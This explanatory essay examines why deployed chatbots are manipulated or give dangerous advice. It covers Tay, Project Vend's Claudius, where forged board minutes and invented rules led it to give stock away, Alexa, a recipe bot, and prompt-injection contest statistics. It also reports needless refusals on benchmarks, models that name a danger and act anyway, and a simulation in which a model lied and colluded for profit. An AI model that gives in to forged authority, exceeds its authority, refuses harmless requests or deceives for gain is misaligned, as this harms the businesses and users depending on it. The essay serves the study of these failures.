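Companies have let chatbots post in public, answer customers and run small shops, and people have talked some of them into decisions that a sensible employee would not have made. Because these incidents were not controlled experiments, they can't cleanly show whether a system lacked the relevant knowledge, failed to apply it, deferred to the person speaking or had no way to check what it was told. But the exchange often makes one explanation more likely than the others.

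### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. It could reply to anyone and post publicly. Users sent it offensive material, and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours it was repeating such material and eventually producing its own. Some of its posts were racist or attacked particular people. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised.

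Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, gave the best-known version of the common-sense explanation in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*: "Tay simply had no idea what it was saying". Others had suggested a list of forbidden words, a human moderator, or a rule against repeating newly learned material in public. Hammond thought these fixes would only make Tay seem smarter. He wanted to give it just enough knowledge to recognise when someone was trying to game it. He had performed improvised comedy for about 20 years, and improvisers have to decide which audience suggestions to ignore.

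Hammond was probably right that Tay understood nothing, but this doesn't explain why Tay failed when similar programs didn't. Microsoft already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which about 40 million people used, and Motherboard notes that it never faced the kind of abuse Tay did. If XiaoIce understood no more than Tay, a lack of understanding was not enough to cause Tay's failure. The comparison is imperfect because the two had different users in different countries.

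Tay's design explains more of what went wrong. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay was supposed to get smarter the more people talked to it. Hammond himself describes a system that recorded what users wrote, cut it up and reassembled it in replies and public tweets. Anyone could therefore supply words that Tay would publish under Microsoft's name. The fixes that Hammond dismissed would have prevented much of this without giving Tay any understanding.

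Tay's lack of common sense mattered, because a person with common sense would have refused to repeat the messages. But it mattered as much as it did because nothing else reliably stopped the posts. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) says that the company had built filters and tested Tay with many groups of users, but had made "a critical oversight" about this attack. Tay is also an odd example of manipulation, because it copied people's messages whether or not they were persuasive.

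### A Chevrolet for a dollar

In 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website. One user got it to agree to sell a new Tahoe for a dollar. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), the agreement was not legally binding, and the vendor, Fullpath, quickly shut the chatbot down on that site. According to The Decoder, another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager at the dealership and got the chatbot to lower the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and include a weekend at a resort.

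The chatbot couldn't check whether Fraser was a manager, and a real manager might well have approved a 7% discount. But the price in the dollar sale was obviously absurd, no matter who proposed it. A model trained on so much text about cars almost certainly knew roughly what they cost, so it probably failed to apply that knowledge or gave in to the user.

Both stories rest on screenshots that The Autopian could not confirm were authentic; it found the chatbots largely locked down about a day later. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the chatbot at a Ford dealer using the same vendor refused when Motor1 asked for a similar bargain.

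### Claudius and the tungsten cubes

Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its own model run a shop, is much more fully documented. In spring 2025, the company and its partner Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to the system prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius owned a vending machine, had the task of making a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

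Claudius decided what to stock and what to charge. It could search the web, keep notes and message its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It also emailed Andon Labs, which was posing as wholesalers.

Anthropic reports that employees talked Claudius into giving them many discount codes. It then let many other customers use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

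Claudius could evidently follow the argument against the discounts, so it didn't lack the knowledge. It may have deferred to the next person who asked. It may also have lost track of its decision, because the shop's history was too long to process all at once and it had to rely on its own notes. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, and says that learning and memory were also serious problems.

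Eagerness to please can't explain all of Claudius's mistakes. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which would have cost $15 online. Claudius could have pleased the customer and made a large profit by saying yes, but it only promised to keep the request in mind. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. In both cases it had the relevant facts and did not act on them.

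Nobody had to deceive Claudius for it to make its most expensive mistake. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without first finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes that it would sell for less than it had paid.

The same employees also tried to order sensitive items and to get instructions for making harmful substances, and Claudius refused. Developers train models to turn down requests like these, but nobody had trained Claudius to protect a profit margin, so it had to work out from a general instruction when a shopkeeper should refuse a customer.

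### Checklists and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and added shops in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and collect payment before placing an order. It also had new instructions to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. As a result, it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

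Anthropic counts these compulsory checks among the most useful changes. It can't say exactly how much they contributed, because the model, the tools and the instructions had also changed, and the employees who were the customers had begun to tire of pushing for discounts.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Some of those customers may have deserved leniency. But Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Seymour.

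During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, one employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it without evidence. The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had proposed "Big Dawg". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

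Another employee reported seeing people take things without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

In a third case, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Whichever side gained from a change in price would pay the other the difference. If the January price had been $0.80, the shop would have owed $60. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts in the United States.

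### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic lent a similar machine to The Wall Street Journal for three weeks. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), which To Vima republished, describes what happened. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge without locks or sensors, and Stern stocked it herself, so Claudius's only information about the shop came from what people told it.

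The first version of Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, but became easier to persuade after nearly 70 journalists joined and began to negotiate. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced that everything would be free for a day. Her colleague Rob Barry invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero.

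It had also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", bottles of wine and a live fish, and it gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, although the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour as its manager. It ended the free offer and for a while refused to lower prices. Long then gave Claudius a forged document saying the business existed partly to bring fun to the newsroom, along with forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, and after some discussion the two agents accepted it and made everything free again.

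Referring the matter to a manager was sensible, and a human employee might have done the same. It didn't help because Seymour had no better way than Claudius to find out who sat on the board. The owners could have given both agents a list of directors, or told them to confirm any policy change with a named person at Andon Labs.

Anthropic and Andon Labs instead suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals and rules because the conversation had grown so long. They could test this by presenting the same forged papers at the start of a new conversation. If Claudius rejected them, the length of the original conversation would be to blame, and if it accepted them, the problem would be its judgement or its inability to check. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the trial, also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the models Claude's ordinary users get, so the trial may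 exaggerate how easily people could fool those models.

### Mistakes that any employee could make

Common sense would have prevented some of these errors outright. In others, a sensible employee would have had reason for suspicion but would have needed a record, or someone to ask, to be sure:

| Decision | What a sensible employee would have noticed | What the employee would have needed to check |
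|---|---|---|
| Offering a staff discount | Nearly every customer is on the staff | Nothing |
| Messaging the thieves | Nobody knows who they are | Nothing |
| Becoming a Soviet machine | The customers work at an American newspaper in 2025 | Nothing |
| Declaring Mihir chief executive | The vote was about a name | How people had voted |
| Quoting a price for metal cubes | The price has to cover the cost | What the cubes cost |
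| Making everything free to comply with a rule | A rule about identity has no bearing on prices | Whether the rule exists |
| Obeying the board minutes | The person who brought them wants free goods | Who the directors are |
| Agreeing to the onion contract | A snack shop has no need to bet on the price of onions | Whether the contract is legal |

The onion contract is the weakest evidence of missing common sense, since hardly any shopkeeper has heard of the Onion Futures Act. The forged minutes are harder to judge, because a new employee who had never met the directors could have believed the minutes were real, particularly if a manager did too. Most employees would still have hesitated before giving away the whole stock, because restarting sales after a day's delay is much easier than getting the goods back.

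A lack of records does not fully excuse how Claudius priced the cubes either. It could search the web from the start, and a person who doesn't know what something costs will usually find out before naming a price. An employer can make up for an employee who forgets to do this by requiring the check every time, as Anthropic did in the second phase. The requirement helps even if the employee never understands the reason for it, but only in situations the employer has foreseen, and Anthropic had not written a procedure for dealing with shoplifters.

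### Larger businesses in 2026

Andon Labs has since given AI agents whole businesses to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna also manages two human employees. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm where another agent, Mona, has a budget and full authority over operations.

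Luna made its best-known mistakes without being tricked by customers. One was ordering too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had forgotten the policy it had written. Forgetting the policy was a record-keeping failure, and the dismissal itself may have been reasonable. By September the shop had few customers and was losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). That can happen under any manager, so it is weak evidence about whether Luna is easy to manipulate.

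A simulation produced nearly the opposite of Claudius's behaviour. In July 2026, Andon Labs published results from a test in which leading models run a vending business for a simulated year. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) quotes TechCrunch's summary that Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded its way to the best result so far. Language models, including Anthropic's, are therefore not always too generous. But a model that cheats for profit in a simulation could still believe forged board minutes in an office, because pursuing profit does not help it identify the real directors.

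### What publicised incidents can show about frequency

To work out a failure rate from publicised tricks, researchers would need to know how many attempts people made. Three embarrassing screenshots would mean a failure rate of 10% if people had tried 30 times, and 0.1% if they had tried 3,000 times. Fullpath's chief executive said that people had been "at it for hours" with the car dealer's chatbot and that most attempts failed. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets before its suspension, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, so even 1,000 offensive ones would have been about 1% of the total. Even at a low rate, though, a few offensive tweets were enough to do the damage.

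News coverage favours funny failures. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls Luna's shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs and admits that reporting on it helps the company. Other failures never become public, because someone who tricks a chatbot into an undeserved refund has good reason to keep quiet and the operator may not notice. Publicised incidents could therefore make manipulation look more or less common than it is.

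Official lists of incidents have similar limits. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in a monitor of harm caused by AI, treats Project Vend as a case of financial loss. Yet Anthropic had set up the newsroom trial so that people would try to break the system, and Graham praised the journalists for how well they did it. A planned test like this should not be counted as the same kind of incident as a fraud against an unsuspecting business.

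Better figures would have to come from operators' own records. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its network of vending machines was still small enough for people to monitor almost every customer interaction, so it could have counted how many times customers tried to manipulate its agents and how often they succeeded. Even that rate would describe unusual customers, since Anthropic's employees began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Ordinary customers would probably try less often, but those who did would be after money instead of a joke and would have more reason to persist.

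## Dangerous answers and needless refusals without any deception

Most people who use a chatbot are not trying to trick it. But a chatbot that overlooks an obvious fact when someone manipulates it can also overlook that fact when the question is honest, and may then give dangerous advice. It can also refuse a harmless request because the request contains an alarming word.

### Warnings and jokes repeated as advice

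In December 2021, a 10-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. It suggested touching a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted phone charger. Her mother, who was in the room, shouted "No, Alexa, no!" According to Deseret News (2021), the stunt had gone viral on TikTok the year before, and experts had warned that it could electrocute people and start fires.

Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* reports that Alexa introduced the idea as something it had found on the web and named the site. The source was reportedly an article about the dangers of such challenges (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child*, 2021). Alexa repeated the description of the stunt but left out the warning. Amazon soon released an update.

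Alexa was reading out a search result, so the episode shows little about how a language model would have handled the article. Google does use a language model to write its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In 2024 they suggested eating one to three rocks a day and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed the answer about rocks and traced it to The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

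Google's blog post about these errors, *AI Overviews*, says that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the answer went viral. Few web pages addressed the question, and one that did was the joke, which a geological software company had republished on its site. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Google also says it designed the feature to show only information that top web results support. That design probably contributed to the mistake, because it tied the model to a page that an adult would have dismissed at once.

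Google made more than a dozen changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire, and relied less on forum posts where they might mislead. It found content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview, but those policies cover harmful or obscene content, so the figure does not measure how often the summaries were wrong. In June, Fortune (2024) reported that the glue answer still sometimes appeared. Fortune also cited an estimate by the marketing company BrightEdge that the share of searches with an Overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the estimate, but if it was roughly right, some of the errors disappeared because the feature answered fewer questions.

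### A recipe bot that accepted cleaning products

In June 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot, which wrote recipes for leftovers. Pekic reports in *New Zealand Supermarket Rolls Out AI-Based Bot To Reduce Food Waste* that it ran on a version of ChatGPT. Users entered at least three ingredients, and the bot combined them into a recipe, even when shoppers entered household products. One recipe would have produced chlorine gas, and The Daily Beast reports that the bot called the result "the perfect nonalcoholic beverage to quench your thirst".

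A company spokesperson complained that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately. Those users were probably experimenting, since hardly anyone plans to cook with cleaning products. But they did not deceive the bot; they told it exactly what the ingredients were. Warnings against mixing cleaning products are common in print, so the model had probably learned them. If so, it failed to apply them when it wrote a cheerful recipe, much as other models overlooked the car when the distance was short.

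The company promised to fine-tune its controls. A program with no common sense could have stopped these recipes by checking each entry against a list of foods, although that check would not catch a recipe that undercooks chicken. Pak'nSave retired the bot in March 2025. By then it had created about 88,300 recipes, according to PAK’nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023).

### Sodium bromide in place of table salt

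The most serious of these cases is also the least certain. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online. The bromide level in his blood was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He began to hallucinate, spent three weeks in hospital, and recovered.

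The man said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. His doctors suspect that the answer concerned some other use, such as cleaning. They never saw the conversation, and they infer only from the timing that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

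Eichenberger and colleagues conclude that AI systems can generate scientific inaccuracies, but an answer about cleaning could have been accurate chemistry. It matters more whether the conversation indicated that someone was going to eat the bromide. If the man mentioned his diet, ChatGPT should have given a completely different answer. If he asked only about chemistry, a human chemist might have answered the same way. Eichenberger and colleagues say a medical expert would be very unlikely to suggest bromide to a patient who wanted a salt substitute, but that expert would know that the person was a patient.

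OpenAI referred reporters to its terms, which tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source. It also said it was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Such training helps in a case like this only if the model recognizes that a question about chloride may be about health.

### Distress mentioned in passing

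In a controlled experiment, unlike in the bromide case, researchers know exactly what the model read. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether models respond to signs of distress that a user mentions while asking for help with something else.

They and three mental health support workers from a London community service wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each with five worrying remarks. In one, the user apologises for replying slowly and says they are not sleeping well. None of the remarks describes a crisis by itself, but together they call for a response.

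Every scenario used the same scripted conversation about everyday tasks, such as answering a friend's message or cooking with pasta and an egg. In one version, all five remarks came in the user's 21st message, and in the other they were spread over the 1st, 6th, 11th, 16th and 21st. Peart and colleagues graded the reply to the 21st message on a five-step scale, from ignoring the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had decided in advance how strong a response each scenario needed.

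Across more than 7,400 conversations with six models, replies were weaker when the remarks were spread out:

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | Suggested any support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
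| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The user revealed the same problems in both versions, and the support workers expected nearly the same response to each, so the difference comes from how the remarks were arranged. The last column shows that a model can notice the distress and still score low. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, usually more gently than the support workers wanted. Grok 4.3 missed the distress more often, failing to acknowledge it in 57% of the spread-out conversations, compared with 1% when the remarks came together.

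The gap may be smaller in practice. Only the reply at the 21st message counted, and a model that had already suggested seeing a doctor at the 16th might reasonably not repeat the advice. Peart and colleagues also ran the models without a system prompt and with reasoning mode off, so the products people use may behave differently.

The support workers' standard is not a human baseline either, because the workers helped write the remarks and knew what to look for. Trained people can also miss a pattern. Peart and colleagues cite six reviews of domestic homicides in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

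Developers have reported much better results. OpenAI said that in its own tests, GPT-5 raised compliance with the company's rules on delusion, psychosis and mania from 27% to 93%. Peart and colleagues point out that the distress in these tests is explicit, so a model could pass them and still miss the same distress in ordinary conversation.

### Noticing a danger and going ahead

A model that recognizes a danger may still not act on it. *DistressBench* (2026), which tested how 25 models respond to people in crisis, found them substantially better at recognizing a crisis than at acting on it.

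In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) found a similar gap when models controlled a robot. Each of his eleven tasks pairs an ordinary instruction with a danger the instruction does not mention. In one, someone asks the robot to move a knife off a cutting board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt tested six models in several settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. If a model declined, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without adding facts about the danger.

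Models chose the dangerous action in 14% of the chats and carried it out in 47% of the runs with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. Across all settings, models had pointed out the danger before 73% of their unsafe actions. In one run, DeepSeek recognized that pouring one bottle into another would release a poisonous gas, but it poured anyway after deciding to mention the gas in its report.

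Missing knowledge cannot explain such failures. A model that describes the danger and then follows the instruction anyway gives the instruction more weight than the danger. Alt suspects that safety training covers conversations better than robot control, which would explain why the same model acts safely in conversation but dangerously when it controls a robot. His percentages are rough because they come from eleven tasks with a simulated robot.

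### Refusing harmless requests

Making a model refuse more often would prevent some of these accidents, but refusing is often wrong too. If a parent asks for a snack recipe for a 20-month-old that uses whole cherry tomatoes, a sensible adult would say that whole ones are a choking hazard and explain how to cut them up. The example comes from *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), which describes SAGE-Eval, a test based on 104 such safety facts. A matching set of harmless questions identifies models that have only learned to refuse.

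Röttger and colleagues created XSTest in 2023 to measure needless refusals. It contains 250 safe prompts that look unsafe. A model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, for instance, because it reacts to the word "kill" and misses what the person is trying to do.

Current models rarely refuse XSTest's safe prompts. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on them, and each model refused between one and seven prompts (0.4% to 2.8%). The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of safe prompts. Developers have had three years to train on prompts like XSTest's, so the low refusal rates may be due more to training on a familiar kind of question than to models understanding what people want. FalseReject's prompts may also be harder to recognize as safe.

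Models that decide whether an agent should act can be overcautious too. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), they held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, and acted in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. But 51 of its 106 cases were designed to provoke needless caution, so agents in ordinary use may hold back less often.

### Wording and the threshold for refusal

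Models may make both errors because they react more to how a request is worded than to the situation behind it. They would then tend to overlook dangers that nobody names and refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. *MENTOR* (2025) makes the argument about overlooked dangers, saying that safeguards often look for explicit intent and so miss harm that depends on context. Peart and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because rearranging the same remarks changed the response.

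The rival explanation is that developers choose how cautious a model should be. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same prompts about biological research, and the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%, a range that wording alone cannot explain. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that described legitimate research. On another set of safe prompts, Jordan found that most of Claude Opus 5's refusals were caused by a separate classifier, a program that screens requests, rather than by the model that writes the answers.

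The invented figures below show how the two explanations can be combined. Each model receives 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones:

| Model | Dangerous requests it helps with | Harmless requests it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Judges by wording, lenient threshold | 40 | 10 |
| Judges by wording, strict threshold | 10 | 40 |
| Judges by the situation | 5 | 5 |

If a developer changes only the threshold for refusing, the model gives fewer dangerous answers but refuses more harmless requests, or the reverse. Reducing both errors requires a model that is better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

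Alt's robot tasks show something like this tradeoff. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took the dangerous action in at most 10% of runs in any setting, but they left 19% to 28% of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished. The three open-weight models finished more of the harmless tasks but also did far more of the dangerous ones. The GPT models left 32% and 41% of harmless laboratory tasks unfinished, compared with 4% and 6% of household ones. The laboratory setting seems to have made them cautious even when the liquid was harmless, although they often stopped to ask how to dispose of it, as a careful person might.

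Other evidence shows that models do more than react to alarming words. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models stopped refusing in 263 cases, although the subject was just as alarming. They were responding to what the person could do with the answer, which is closer to judging the situation.

Reacting to wording is therefore a plausible cause of many missed dangers and some needless refusals, while the developer's threshold largely determines which error a model makes more often. Neither explains why a model would describe a danger and go ahead anyway. That may depend on how its developer ranks the user's request against the user's welfare. Peart and colleagues note that under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should share information that users would want even if they haven't asked for it, while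 under OpenAI's, models should never override what the user or developer has asked for. They cannot tell whether this difference in guidelines caused the differences in their results.

They propose giving one model the same spread-out conversations under two system prompts, one telling it to look out for the user's wellbeing and the other to help only with what the user asks. If the first prompt produced much stronger responses, the model could already recognize the distress and had been giving it too little priority. The experiment would also need conversations in which the user mentions one late night and nothing else is wrong, to check that the model does not recommend a doctor to everyone who is tired.

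## Whether better models are harder to exploit

If a lack of common sense makes chatbots exploitable, models with better judgement should be harder to manipulate. By late 2026, the leading models resisted hidden instructions much better than those of a year earlier. But developers had also trained them specifically against such attacks and added filters, neither of which improves a model's general judgement. The improvement therefore supports the common-sense explanation only to the extent that it came from better general ability.

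### How often attacks succeed

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a contest in which 464 people tried to make 13 models obey instructions hidden in emails, web pages and code. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts. In most tasks, an attempt counted as a success only if the model took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several developers helped design the contest, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

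These rates depend heavily on the test. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually can't, but their attempts varied in quality. In another Gray Swan test, which used only very strong attacks, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

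Comparisons are more reliable when models face the same attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's next generation, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, had the best results in a later Gray Swan comparison, failing 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Other recent models failed much more often, including Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3% and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%.

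Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures in its system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares four of its models on two tests. The first uses 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan contest and measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The second places professional testers' attacks in 129 simulated browsing tasks, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic ran the browsing test both without safeguards and with its strongest filters. These are the results in reasoning mode:

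| Model | Gray Swan test, within 15 attempts | Browsing, per attempt | Browsing with filters, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% | 0% |

Opus 5 was clearly more resistant than Opus 4.8. OpenAI's models hardly changed on the Gray Swan test, going from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but the other companies' models may have had some.

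A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the rate for 15 attempts would have been about 38% (1 − 0.969^15 ≈ 0.38). The successes were therefore probably concentrated in certain scenarios, where the model had particular weaknesses that an attacker could look for.

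Figures from different system cards are harder to compare. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a coding test in February 2026, while Anthropic later reported a 7.03% attack success rate for Opus 4.8. The newer model may have been worse at resisting attacks, but the automated attacker may also have improved. In the later test, the attacker had practised on older models, which could make the newest ones look safer than they are.

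### General ability

A model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it resists attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared the contest results with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. More able models were slightly more resistant (r = −0.31), but with 13 models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better: attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5.

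Science questions do not measure common sense, so a weak correlation with them is only indirect evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the car wash question in Opper's runs, but attackers in the contest succeeded far less often against Sonnet. One question is not enough to draw a conclusion, and a better study would compare resistance to attacks with scores on a broad test of everyday reasoning.

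Ability can also make an attack more effective. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models long computer tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the files and program output they had to read. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often carried out the hidden instruction as if it were a necessary part of the job, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

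That looks like a lack of common sense in a very capable model. The newer GPT-5.4 did better, with a rate of 12.6%. But a separate check for concrete evidence, such as stolen files or altered passwords, put its rate at 19.6%, compared with 25.8% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so the figure does not show resistance.

A reasoning mode has an inconsistent effect on how easily models are exploited, though it should help if they fail mainly because they don't apply what they know. In Anthropic's coding test, it lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browsing test it raised the rate from 17.8% to 31.5%.

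The results for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 are also hard to explain by general judgement. Anthropic describes its Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5, and Mythos 5 was more resistant than Sonnet 5 in the Gray Swan test. But in the browsing test, without filters, Mythos 5 failed about 32 times as often. Better judgement should have helped it in both tests.

A model that resists hidden instructions may still be susceptible to ordinary persuasion. Opus 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks in the Gray Swan test, but in Jordan's experiment it became much more willing to grant a mild request after refusing a larger one.

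### Training and reminders

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained a model to find successful attacks so that it could train its other models to withstand them. The technical paper, also called *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 was substantially more robust than GPT-5.1 in every evaluation. GPT-5.1 had already received robustness training, but without such a strong automated attacker. Since GPT-5.6 is also a newer model, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from training against the stronger attacker. The gain was also uneven. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had few failures when attackers wrote directly in the chat, but more when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

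An experiment on a small model, Qwen3-4B, separates the effect of training from that of ability more cleanly. Researchers retrained copies of the model on two collections of successful attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). They then tested the copies against unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their known weakness. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks failed on up to 19 tasks, while the copy trained on 4,282 failed on up to 11. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in new words. This resembles Marcus and Davis's complaint that developers correct individual mistakes without fixing the general problem.

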